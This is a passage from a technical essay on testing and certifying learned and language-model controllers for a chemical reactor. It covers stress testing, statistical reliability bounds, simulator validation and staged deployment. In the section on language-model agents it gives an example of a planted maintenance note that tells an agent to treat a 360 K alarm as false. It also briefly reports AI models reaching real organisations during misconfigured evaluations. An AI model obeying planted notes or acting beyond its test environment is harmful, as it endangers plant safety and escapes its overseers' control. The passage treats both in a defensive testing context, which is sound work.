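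A run ends when the time is up or when the temperature reaches 370 K, at which point the trip would take over. Testers also need a rule for runs in which the simulator crashes. Its equations are most likely to break down in extreme states, so discarding crashed runs could remove the worst results. Vyas and Mercangöz count a crash as a plant stop and record the cause separately.

Some scenarios have no good outcome. In 4 of OperAItor's 20 scenarios, all with a loss of condenser cooling, none of the single actions that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated could have saved the plant. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes a stirred-tank reactor in which fouling gradually forces the cooling valve fully open, after which only a lower feed rate can hold the temperature. The policy in the running example can't change the feed, so the best result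 there is a timely handover. Testers should check the handover in separate runs with the monitor and fallback switched on.

### From a requirement to a number

A run that peaks at 352 K and one that peaks at 369.9 K both meet the requirement "temperature stays below 370 K", but the second almost failed. Testers can record the difference by giving each run a margin,

ρ = min [370 − T(t)],

where T(t) is the temperature at time t and the minimum covers the whole run. A run that peaks at 364 K has a margin of 6 K, and one that reaches 371 K has a margin of −1 K, which is a failure. Measured against the certificate's stricter limit of 365 K, the first run has a margin of only 1 K.

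T has to be the simulator's true temperature, because a stuck thermometer would show a comfortable margin while the vessel overheated. The simulator also has to record T often enough to catch a brief crossing. A rig that records twice a minute could miss one, since the reactor warms by 6 K in half a minute at the worst-case rate of 0.2 K per second.

Signal temporal logic is a notation for requirements with time limits, and it includes rules for calculating their margins. For example, G[0,60](T < 365) means the temperature stays below 365 K at every moment from minute 0 to minute 60. The margin of this requirement is the smallest value of 365 − T(t) within that hour.

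A test can miss a failure that happens just after its time window ends. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. One run reaches 119.6 at the end of the window and exceeds 120 shortly afterwards, but it still passes with a margin of +0.4. A reactor that is still heating up at minute 60 could pass in the same way. To catch this, testers can add a second requirement that the temperature stays within 2 K of the setpoint from minute 50 to minute 60.

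A run has to meet both requirements, so its overall margin is the smaller of their two margins. Suppose the reactor peaks at 362 K and stays within 0.5 K of the setpoint for the last ten minutes. The margins are 3 K for the peak and 1.5 K for the setpoint, so the overall margin comes from the setpoint requirement, which the run met easily. Vyas and Mercangöz avoid this problem by dividing each margin by its value in normal operation. The margins become 3/15 = 0.2 and 1.5/2 = 0.75, so the overall margin is 0.2 and comes from the peak temperature. The division also lets testers combine margins measured in kelvins with margins measured in bars.

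### Grids and random samples

The simplest search tries every combination on a grid. With five quantities and ten values for each, that takes 100,000 runs, or 28 hours at one second per run. With ten quantities it takes ten billion runs, or more than 300 years. A grid also misses failures between its points, which is a danger with a neural network whose output changes sharply in a small part of its input range.

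In random sampling, testers draw scenarios according to how likely they are. The share of runs that fail then estimates how often the policy would fail in the simulated plant. But if one scenario in 10,000 causes a failure, a test of 1,500 runs has only a 14% chance of including at least one such scenario.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compare random sampling with the best tools from a 2025 competition, in which each tool had ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations per requirement. On a steam condenser with a neural-network controller, random sampling never found a failure, while a tool called FReaK found one in every attempt, after 45 simulations on average. But for one requirement on a line of cars following each other, random sampling needed 28.5 simulations on average to find a failure, and the best competition tool needed 31.4. Random sampling is a sensible first step, since it takes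 little work to set up and is sometimes enough.

### Searching for the lowest margin

Falsification works by minimising the margin. An optimisation program picks a scenario, the simulator runs it, and the program uses the resulting margin to choose the next one. It stops when the margin falls below zero or the budget runs out. For the reactor, a search might go like this.

| Run | Flow dip | Reactant in the tank | Heat transfer lost | Peak | Margin to 365 K |
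| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15% | Half the maximum | 0% | 354 K | 11 K |
| 2 | 30% | Half the maximum | 0% | 357 K | 8 K |
| 3 | 30% | 90% of the maximum | 0% | 362 K | 3 K |
| 4 | 30% | 90% of the maximum | 15% | 366 K | −1 K |

Each change lowered the margin, so the program kept it and tried another. This works only if the margin shrinks as scenarios get closer to failure. In the competition's car tasks, some requirements concern the selected gear, which changes in whole steps, so many different scenarios have the same margin. Every requirement would have this problem if testers recorded only pass or fail. On the two hardest gear requirements, random sampling found a failure in one of ten attempts and three of ten, respectively. FReaK found one every time, because it builds a simplified model of the system and searches that as well.

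A search can also settle on a scenario that is worse than similar ones but not the worst overall. Repeating the search from different starting scenarios helps, but a search that finds no failure still doesn't prove that the policy is safe.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues let a language model choose the scenarios. For 6 of 21 requirements, it found a failure in the first simulation of every attempt, because names like "throttle" and "speed" make the worst case easy to guess. It ranked first or joint first on 14 requirements, but it never found the steam condenser's failure in ten attempts of up to 100 simulations. A plant engineer could probably make the obvious guesses too, and should try them before anyone runs a long search.

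### An adversary that prefers likely failures

Falsification can find a failure that occurs only when a deep dip, a stuck thermometer and a feed surge happen within the same minute. Engineers may reasonably fix a more likely failure first. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the total probability of failure.

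Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes using a reinforcement-learning program as the adversary. At each time step, the program chooses a disturbance, such as a change in coolant flow or an error in a reading. The simulator applies it, lets the controller respond, and returns its likelihood and whether a failure has occurred.

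The adversary then gets a reward of zero for the step that reaches a failure, or a large penalty if the run ends without one. At every other step, the reward is roughly the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so less likely disturbances reduce the total more. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, the adversary gets the highest total reward by causing a failure through the most likely sequence of disturbances.

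Suppose one run in a hundred includes a deep dip, and the policy fails if either the valve or the thermometer is stuck at that moment. Using the frequencies in the list of faults, the probability of a dip with a stuck valve is 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004 (base-10 logarithm −3.4). With a stuck thermometer, it is about 0.0000055 (−5.3). The adversary will therefore target the valve. Testers can guide the adversary before it finds any failure by also rewarding it for getting close to one, for example by lowering the temperature margin.

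*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied the method to a prototype system that warns pilots of other aircraft, searching for the most likely ways for two planes to come dangerously close. It also describes a version that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. For the reactor, this version could compare a retrained policy with its predecessor, or the policy with the old PID loop, and show where the new controller is worse.

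Koren and colleagues point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of every other failure. But this holds only if the adversary has found the most likely failure, and they warn that the search can get stuck. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than an older search method did, so the older method had not found the most likely one. The limit also doesn't apply to the total probability of failure, since a thousand different failures, each with a probability of one in 100,000, add up to 1%. The result also depends on the likelihoods that the testers entered. If they underestimate how often the valve sticks, the adversary will avoid failures that involve a stuck valve.

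### From a search to a decision

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses a search to decide whether a trained policy may run. It starts with a deployment contract, which sets out how likely each stress condition is, the highest acceptable failure rate (5% of scenarios) and the fallback controller. Each simulated run gets a score of 1 minus a weighted sum of the rate of limit violations, a measure of the worst outcomes and the recovery time. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure.

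The method then looks for the boundary between conditions the policy can handle and conditions it can't. After 50 initial runs, a statistical model predicts the score for untried conditions and how uncertain each prediction is. The next run tests conditions that are likely under the contract and whose predicted score is close to 0.8 but very uncertain. If the reactor's policy clearly copes with a 10% dip and clearly fails at 60%, the next runs test depths in between, mostly ones that actually occur.

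A small neural network predicts a policy's failure risk from the search results. Jang and colleagues trained it on 200 policies and checked it on about 500 others, made by combining 18 training settings with 28 random seeds. They ran each of the 500 on fresh scenarios from the contract, because the boundary search deliberately collects difficult cases. They labelled a policy unsafe if it failed more than 5% of these fresh scenarios.

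The method adds an allowance, calculated from the network's underestimates on these policies, to the predicted risk of any new policy. It approves the policy if the sum is at most 5% and rejects it if the prediction alone is above 5%. Otherwise, it abstains and the plant keeps its fallback, a PID or MPC controller.

The method therefore guarantees that the chance of a policy being both approved and unsafe is at most 10%. This is weaker than it sounds, because if only one submitted policy in ten is unsafe, approving all of them would satisfy it. If the method approves one policy in five, half of the approved ones could be unsafe.

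The measured results were better than the guarantee. Jang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process against 14 baselines: four conventional control methods, five reinforcement-learning methods and five other search or decision methods.

| Result, averaged over both processes | DEPLOY-RL | Baseline with the fewest unsafe approvals |
| --- | --- | --- |
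| Approved policies that were unsafe | 4.4% | 8.6% |
| Policies that received a definite yes or no | 88.6% | 79.8% |
| Simulated runs per search | 152 | 320 |

On Tennessee Eastman alone, 5.1% of approved policies were unsafe. A simpler boundary search needed 185 runs, so most of the saving in runs comes from searching near the boundary rather than from the more complex method. Weighting by the contract mattered more for accuracy, since without it the share of approved policies that were unsafe rose to 8.2%.

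The guarantee also assumes that the calibration policies and the one under test are as if drawn at random from the same pool. A supplier breaks this assumption by training a thousand policies and submitting the one with the best score, or by using a different training method. For a language-model agent, it isn't clear what the pool of 500 similar agents would be.

The contract has to match the plant as well. When conditions differed from the contract by 30%, unsafe approvals rose to 19.4%, or 9.2% with continued recalibration. All of these results come from simulation, and the paper mill's "safety" limits were on the weight and moisture of the paper.

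The default thresholds would be too loose for the reactor. In the contract that Jang and colleagues used, 70% of scenarios were normal and 30% stressful. A policy that never fails in normal conditions could therefore fail one stressful scenario in six and still count as safe. The reactor's engineers could use the search and the option to abstain, but they would need a separate limit for each hazard, such as 1% for flow dips.

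### What coverage can count

Testers can count how many HAZOP deviations have at least one scenario and how many combinations of faults they have tried. To measure how much of the envelope the simulated reactor has visited, they can divide the envelope into cells by temperature and concentration and count the cells that at least one run has entered. An empty cell near 353 K and maximum concentration would be an obvious gap.

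The number of possible combinations grows quickly. The nine entries in the reactor's list make 36 pairs and 84 triples, before counting variations in size or timing. The 20 scenarios in OperAItor use ten faults, which make 45 pairs, but only 14 of those pairs occur in any scenario. Vyas and Mercangöz chose some of those 14 because the faults interact, which is a better use of a limited number of tests than choosing pairs at random.

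All these percentages depend on a list that people wrote. If nobody thought of a contractor leaving cleaning solvent in the feed tank, the testers can reach 100% without simulating it. They may also know of a hazard that the simulator can't represent. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) scored nine disturbances on a real sodium loop but could reproduce only seven on a simulated chemical plant, which lacked the equipment and measurements needed for the other two. Some mismatch was inevitable because the two processes were different, but a simulator of the right plant can also leave out pipes and sensors.

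Two teams working separately can estimate roughly how many hazards they have both missed. If one finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. Together they have found 50, so perhaps ten remain. But the estimate assumes that the teams' oversights are unrelated, and engineers with the same training tend to overlook the same things. The plant should therefore add a scenario after every incident or near miss that wasn't on the list.

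### Tests for language-model agents

An agent may handle a scenario well in one run and badly in the next. If it fails in 10% of runs, a single run will miss the failure 90% of the time, and testers need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Vyas and Mercangöz ran 500 tests, but only one for each combination of settings and scenario, and acknowledge that this doesn't establish reliability. In one series, the plant stopped in 9 of 20 scenarios when the agent acted unchecked and in 11 when a second call to the model reviewed its actions, a difference that could easily disappear if the tests were repeated.

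For the models they ran locally, they set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable output each time. This reduces the variation, but a plant that relied on the results would have to use the same setting. Testers should also reword the alarms and procedures and repeat the scenarios to see whether the results change.

In OperAItor, the simulated plant pauses while the agent decides, so an agent that looks reliable in the test may act too late in the real plant. The reactor's rig should therefore keep the simulation running during every decision.

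The text an agent reads may be out of date. The shift log may list the spare pump as ready although fitters removed it that morning, or the agent may receive an old version of a procedure. Someone may also write hostile text, such as a maintenance note instructing the agent to treat the 360 K alarm as false. Testers can run the same physical scenario several times with the misleading text and several times without it, then compare the margins. If the typical margin is 8 K without the text and −1 K with it, the text is the likely cause of the drop.

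NREC's tool similarly feeds out-of-range or otherwise abnormal numerical values through a system's external interfaces until the system behaves unsafely. It doesn't need the source code. Gu and colleagues used a language model as the adversary. They gave it the task and the current state, and it returned a false state. Testers could have a model write misleading shift notes in the same way. Hostile notes have no natural rate of occurrence, so results from tests with them should be reported separately from the failure rate.

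An agent under test sends real commands to whatever the rig connects it to. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A rig for the reactor's agent should therefore have no route to the working plant, the company's other networks or the open internet, and should contain only dummy passwords. If the agent's base model runs on a provider's servers, the rig needs one outside connection, which the testers should restrict to that provider. Before the first run, someone who didn't build the rig should check that no other traffic can leave it. Testers should disconnect the plant's own computer and cooling valve from the live reactor before using them in a test.

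## How much do passed tests prove about a real plant?

If the policy keeps the reactor below 365 K in 300 simulated flow dips, engineers have a fairly good estimate of how often it fails in the simulator. They know less about how often it would fail in the plant, because the real jacket, valve and reaction may behave differently. Running more simulations makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct errors in the simulator.

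### Three divided by p

A policy that fails with probability p on each run passes n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want a policy that is worse than the claim to have at most a 5% chance of passing, so they need

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The same rule applies to hours of operation if failures occur at a constant average rate. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the amounts for the targets in IEC 61508, including these.

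| Claim | Failure-free evidence for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fails on at most 1 run in 100 | 300 runs | 460 runs |
| Fails on at most 1 run in 1,000 | 3,000 runs | 4,600 runs |
| At most 10⁻⁵ failures per hour | 300,000 hours (34 years) | 460,000 hours (52 years) |
| At most 10⁻⁶ failures per hour | 3 million hours (340 years) | 4.6 million hours (525 years) |

The learned controller at ENEOS has run for about 35,000 hours. Even if it had no dangerous failures in that time, that record only rules out rates above about three dangerous failures in four years.

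*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% describes how likely the test is to reject a bad system, not how likely a particular policy is to be good. If a supplier submits twenty policies that each fail on slightly more than 1% of dips, at least one will probably pass.

Testers can allow for one failure, but only if they decide this in advance. They then need about 470 runs instead of 300 to support the 1% claim. If the supplier retrains the policy after a failure, the count starts again, because the earlier runs tested a different policy.

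According to Ladkin and Littlewood, the rule also requires the record to contain every failure, and future inputs to follow exactly the same distribution as past ones. Their example is software with a maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on. Years of faultless operation at sites where that combination never occurred don't show how the software will behave at a site where it does. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program didn't depend on satellite navigation, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

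For the reactor, testers have to draw new values of the dip, the concentration and the fouling for every run, because three hundred runs with a clean jacket provide almost no evidence about how the controller handles a fouled one.

The reactor's log should also record whether each error by its safety monitor was a needless intervention or a failure to intervene. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a car's safety monitor that can fail in these two ways. If the log counts them together, even an analyst who tries to be cautious can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

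### Targets that testing can't reach

In 1993 two papers argued that testing could not demonstrate the reliability designers wanted from the most critical software. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met this target would run for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

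Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a standard model of this process to data from six programs. For one of them, testers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause the most failures usually show up early, so each later fix takes more testing and improves the program less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and so can retraining a policy.

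Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what a perfect record is worth to someone who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

So after a thousand hours without failure, the chance of another thousand is 50%, and the chance of another ten thousand is only 9%. This observer would have to watch a billion hours without failure before giving even odds of another billion.

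A good development record also supports only modest claims. If a supplier's method has succeeded on all n previous projects, and nobody had an opinion about the method beforehand, the probability that it succeeds on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successful policies at other plants, that is 90%. Even this figure assumes that the new reactor resembles the others, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software projects.

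How much reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available about it, so these arguments don't set a universal limit. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that people often wrongly credit them with proposing a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, but another part of the standard recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

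### Asking less of each part

The reactor's policy doesn't need ultra-high reliability, because the trip and the relief valve back it up. Under the hazard analysis, the policy may push the reactor towards the trip point once a year. By the 3/p rule, three years without an excursion would demonstrate that rate directly. The trip is allowed to fail on one demand in 200, and engineers could support that figure with 600 successful tests. Both figures can be tested, although the burst rate that the layers achieve together is too low for anyone to test.

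This works as long as the parts don't fail together. Suppose the policy fails on 1% of dips and the fallback also fails on 1%. If the failures are independent, both fail on one dip in 10,000. But if both fail whenever the jacket is badly fouled, and it is badly fouled for 0.5% of dips, they fail together on at least 50 dips in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in programs written by separate teams. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the other is more likely to fail too. Testers should therefore run the policy and the fallback through the same difficult scenarios instead of multiplying their separate failure rates.

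A simple component also permits a different type of claim. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from the probability that a program has no relevant faults at all, written p₀ here. If a faulty version would fail on each demand with probability q, the probability of surviving n demands is

p₀ + (1 − p₀)(1 − q)ⁿ.

However large n becomes, this never falls below p₀. An assessor with good grounds to be 99% confident that the trip's short program has no dangerous faults can therefore put the chance that such faults will never cause a failure at 99% or more. It's hard to see what could justify such a figure for a neural network, so the argument is much more useful for the trip than for the policy.

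### Counting what the engineers already know

In a Bayesian argument, engineers state how confident they were before the test and then update that confidence with the results. The usual objection is that they have to invent a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, and when the data contain few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on that distribution.

Zhao and colleagues avoid most of this by asking for much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than an ambitious goal ε. Their method then finds the distribution that fits this statement and gives the least favourable answer. After n runs without failure, the confidence that the failure probability is at most p is at least

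θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

In the worst case, a good policy barely meets the goal and a bad one is barely worse than the claimed failure rate p, so the two are as hard as possible to tell apart. Suppose the goal for the reactor's dips is one failure in 1,000 runs and the claim is one in 100. Reaching 95% confidence then takes about 80 runs if θ, the prior probability that the policy is good, is 90%, 330 if it is 50% and 570 if it is 10%. The ordinary rule requires 300 runs in every case.

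A cautious Bayesian calculation can require more testing than the classical one. In Zhao and colleagues' example, showing that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers takes 275 million fatality-free miles by the classical method. The Bayesian method takes 69 million with strong prior confidence (90%) and 476 million with weak confidence (10%). Because of the prior statement, no amount of testing will support a claim better than the goal ε.

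It is hard to justify a value for θ. For a conventional safety system, an assessor can look at how similar systems performed over years of use. Learned controllers have almost no such history, so setting θ = 90% would mostly reflect the supplier's optimism. If the engineers base θ on simulated runs, they must not count those runs again in n.

### Making rare failures appear more often

The 3/p rule treats every run alike, but engineers who know which conditions are dangerous can estimate a small failure probability with far fewer runs. A search for failures doesn't give such an estimate by itself, because it picks bad cases without tracking how often they occur.

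Importance sampling does keep track of how likely each test case is in real operation. Suppose one dip in 1,000 is deep and comes when the tank is full of reactant, and the policy fails on a fifth of these dips but on no others. Its true failure probability is then 0.0002 per dip. With ordinary random sampling, testers would need about 500,000 runs to measure that to within about 10%.

Instead, they draw half of 1,000 runs from the dangerous dips. Since these now appear 500 times too often, each counts as only 0.002 of a run. About 100 of the 500 will fail, and the estimate is

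100 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0002,

again to within about 10%.

Now suppose the policy also fails whenever a drifting thermometer coincides with a shallow dip, and nobody knows about this weakness. The coincidence happens in another one in 1,000 dips, so the true failure probability is 0.0012. Only 500 of the testers' runs cover ordinary conditions, and there is a 61% chance that none includes the coincidence. The testers would then report a failure probability of 0.0002 with a small margin of error, although the policy fails six times as often.

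They can guard against this by reporting the 500 ordinary runs separately. With no failures among them, the 3/p rule supports an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate outside the dangerous group. That is 30 times the headline estimate and a fairer figure for hazards nobody thought of. Salako and Muhammad add that such methods typically need either detailed data or a validated simulation model.

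Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure in steps. Testers start 1,000 runs, and 100 of them reach 355 K. They start 1,000 continuations from those 100 states, with fresh random disturbances, and 100 reach 360 K. Of another 1,000 continuations from there, 50 reach 365 K, the failure temperature. The estimated failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005. At that rate, 3,000 ordinary runs would have contained only one or two failures.

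Splitting misses failures that don't start with a rising temperature if it measures progress by temperature alone. If unreacted material builds up while the tank stays at 350 K and then reacts all at once, the runs heading for failure look no worse than the others early on, and testers rarely pick them to continue. Most estimates of the failure probability will then be too low. A better measure of progress is the distance to the boundary of the recoverable states, which accounts for concentration.

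### Is the simulator right where it matters?

For slow processes, computing time is no longer much of an obstacle. Butler and Finelli allowed for an exception when testers can run a slow system much faster than real time. If the reactor's simulator covers an hour in one second, it simulates 3,000 one-hour dips in 50 minutes and 3 million hours in 35 days. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point in 2011 but warned that other doubts then become the main concern, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results are trustworthy.

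Engineers usually validate a process model by fitting it to some plant records and checking its predictions against others. For the reactor, they would compare the predicted size and timing of temperature peaks after real dips with the recorded values. They should also make small deliberate changes to the cooling flow, because a well-controlled reactor varies too little for its normal records to test the model well.

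Good agreement at 350 K can hide a serious error at 370 K. Suppose the model's rate is exactly right at 350 K, but the true value of E/R is 9,625 K, 10% higher than the model's 8,750 K. At 352 K the real reaction releases 1.4% more heat than the model predicts, which plant instruments would probably miss. At 360 K the difference is 7%, and at 370 K it is 14%. The error grows in the temperature range where the cooling system can already barely remove enough heat.

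Other errors have no effect in normal running. A second reaction might begin above 365 K, or a valve that moves smoothly between 40% and 60% might stick when it has to open fully. The engineers can heat small samples in a laboratory calorimeter to measure the reaction at high temperature, and test the valve over its whole range during a shutdown. Records of past upsets are especially valuable because they come from the real vessel.

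Some industries have standards for judging a model's credibility. Under NASA-STD-7009, developers rate a model from 0 to 4 on several factors, including how well they checked it against reality and where its input data came from. ASME V&V 40, written for medical devices, bases the required rigour on how much a decision depends on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. By those criteria, a simulator that provides most of the evidence for a reactor's policy needs very thorough validation. Neither standard specifies how many kelvins of error a reactor model may have at 370 K, so the plant has to set and defend that figure.

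### Adding simulator error to the bound

A real dip can end in failure in two ways: the simulator would have predicted the failure, or it would have predicted a pass. So

failure probability in the plant ≤ failure probability in the simulator + δ,

where δ is the probability of a dip that the policy survives in the simulator but not in the plant. After 300 failure-free runs, the simulated part is at most 1%. If engineers then reproduce 60 real dips in the simulator and find no such disagreement, the 3/p rule gives δ ≤ 5%. The total is 6%, with at least 90% confidence, because either limit could be wrong. A million more simulated runs would reduce it only to about 5%.

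Getting δ down to 1% this way takes 300 real dips, enough that the engineers could almost do without the simulator. They can learn more from each comparison by measuring how far the predicted peak temperature was from the real one. Even if the peaks never differ by more than 1 K, the 5 K between the test limit of 365 K and the trip may not be enough. Most of the real peaks will have been near 354 K, and the error in E/R shows why the model could be much less accurate at 365 K.

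The validation itself might be flawed. Strigini (2025) gives the example of new airliner models. If 90% of them have an accident on at most one flight in 10 million, but the other 10% have an accident on one flight in 100, a passenger on a newly certified model accepts a risk of about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the certification was wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where assessments made before operation were badly mistaken, and want risk figures to include that possibility explicitly.

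Suppose the reactor's engineers are 90% sure that their simulator is sound and the policy fails on 1% of dips. If they are wrong, it fails on 20%. The figure they should use is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029.

With 20 dips a year, that makes about 0.6 excursions, three times the 0.2 that the certificate allows.

Zhao and colleagues developed a formula for carrying over evidence when a car moves to a new city, and it also fits the move from simulator to plant. In this example, the goal and claim are the same as before, θ is 90%, and the engineers are also 90% confident that the policy fails no more often in the plant than in the simulator. Their guaranteed confidence in the 1% claim then never rises above about 85%, however many simulated dips the policy passes. After roughly 200 passes it starts to fall, because a very long perfect record increasingly suggests that the simulator is too easy.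 To reach 95%, they would need about 130 failure-free dips in the real plant, or six and a half years of ordinary operation.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds a similar ceiling for self-driving vehicles. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, adding 1,000 from the old one raised the guaranteed confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%, and adding more old scenarios would hardly have helped. Both calculations are deliberately pessimistic, and a better-validated simulator raises the ceiling. Engineers who have already run a few hundred simulated dips should therefore spend their next month validating the model.

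### From simulation to full authority

The plant can collect real evidence gradually, giving the policy more authority as its record grows.

| Stage | At the reactor | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | Thousands of dips an hour | How often the policy fails in the model, including in rare combinations of faults | Effects that the model leaves out |
| Hardware in the loop | The plant's own computer and cooling valve, connected to a simulated reactor | Delays, wiring mistakes, how the real valve moves | Whether the simulated chemistry is right |
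| Running alongside | The policy reads live data and records the valve positions it would choose; the PID loop stays in control | Whether real readings confuse it, and how often the plant leaves the envelope | What would happen if the plant obeyed it |
| Supervised operation | The policy moves the valve within narrow limits while an operator watches | How it controls the real process in common conditions | How it copes with rare faults, or without the operator |
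| Full authority | The policy runs as certified, with monitor, fallback and trip active | How often the fallback actually takes over | Rare failures, for many years |

Hardware-in-the-loop tests run in real time, so 300 one-hour dips take twelve and a half days. That is enough for the 1% claim, but a claim of one in 10,000 needs 30,000 runs, which would take more than three years.

The self-driving golf cart that Bloomfield and colleagues tested shows why laboratory tests are worth doing after virtual ones. In the laboratory, the sensor meant to cover the camera's blind spot missed some obstacles there, a problem that hadn't appeared in the virtual tests. Those tests had simulated only a narrow part of the sensor's view, because the full simulation was too slow. But the laboratory also caused errors. The room was so small that the team had scaled down all the distances, and the cameras were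 less accurate at close range, so testers have to find out whether a fault comes from the controller or the test rig.

Running alongside the PID loop exposes the policy to real noise and real operators at no risk, but the loop still controls the valve. If the policy would have opened the valve to 40% and the loop opens it to 55%, the record shows the result of 55%. After a few minutes, the policy is responding to a reactor state that its own actions would not have produced.

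A similar problem affects the later stages. When the monitor takes over from the policy and the temperature stays safe, the engineers can't tell from the outcome whether the takeover was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts of self-driving cars reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention. They note that the answer depends on the model used for the reconstruction, so some of the doubt about the simulator applies here too.

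There is still little published evidence on how well learned controllers transfer to real equipment. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, find that their use has remained largely confined to simulations and games, and that success there hasn't led to widespread adoption in industry. The best-documented plant case is ENEOS, whose simulator-trained policy needed no manual takeover in its first 35 days of closed-loop control. This is good evidence for the simulator, since serious errors in it would probably have become apparent within days. But it is weak evidence of reliability, because 35 failure-free days rule out only rates above about 31 failures a year. The phased introduction at Fadhili adds little evidence because no failure counts have been published.

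Supervised operation is much better at catching large errors than small ones. The engineers in our example feared a 10% chance that their policy fails on 20% of dips. If it handles its first 20 real dips, about a year's worth, that chance falls to about 0.2%, and the overall figure drops from 0.029 to 0.010. Had they feared a failure rate of 5% instead, the same year would only have reduced the chance from 10% to 4.6%.

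*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns this into a method for introducing a new system. Operators limit its use to keep the risk acceptable, and safe operation then justifies extending that use. Rushby and colleagues suggest that aircraft certification already works this way. Test flights can't support a prediction for the whole life of a fleet, but they may support one for the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. Those six months then provide evidence for the next six.

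Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, would accept some uncertainty when a system enters service if its expected safety is acceptable and feedback from operation reduces the uncertainty quickly. People near the system bear the risk in the meantime. At the reactor, feedback is slow, because at 20 dips a year it would take 15 years to reach 300. The case for starting anyway is that the trip and the fallback limit the harm if the policy turns out worse than expected. Engineers can also create mild dips on purpose when the tank holds little reactant, but those won't test the dangerous combination of a deep dip and a full tank.

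Fifteen similar reactors would produce 300 dips in a single year, but those dips can be counted together only if the reactors are similar enough. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats the claim that a pilot describes the rest of a fleet as an assumption to check at each site, and Zhao and colleagues show how much more evidence is needed when that assumption is in slight doubt. In their example, a company needs 69 million fatality-free miles to support a safety claim for one city. If it is 99% confident that a second city is no more dangerous, it needs another 19 million miles there. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the first city required.

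The same figures apply when a new software version replaces an old one. A supplier that retrains the policy every three months may therefore never build much of a record for any one version. The plant's operators would learn more by keeping one version in service for a full year of dips.

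## What do the existing open test suites measure?

Most research groups don't have a plant where they can watch one controller for a year, so they compare controllers on public test suites, which are free and give results much sooner. Most suites measure how well a controller performs, and some also record how often it breaks a limit. No suite yet shows whether a controller is safe enough for a particular plant.

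### The Tennessee Eastman process

Eastman, an American chemical company, released the best-known simulated plant in the early 1990s for research on controlling a whole plant instead of a single tank. According to *Features of Linear Models that May Compromise Model-Based, Plant-Wide Control Techniques* (2022), Eastman based it on a real process but altered some details to protect its trade secrets. The plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor that returns unreacted gas to the reactor, and a column that purifies the product. Four heat-releasing reactions occur in the reactor at once, and the recycled gas spreads disturbances from one unit to the others. *Advantages of OKID-ERA Identification in Control Systems* (2022) describes the process as strongly nonlinear and unstable without control.

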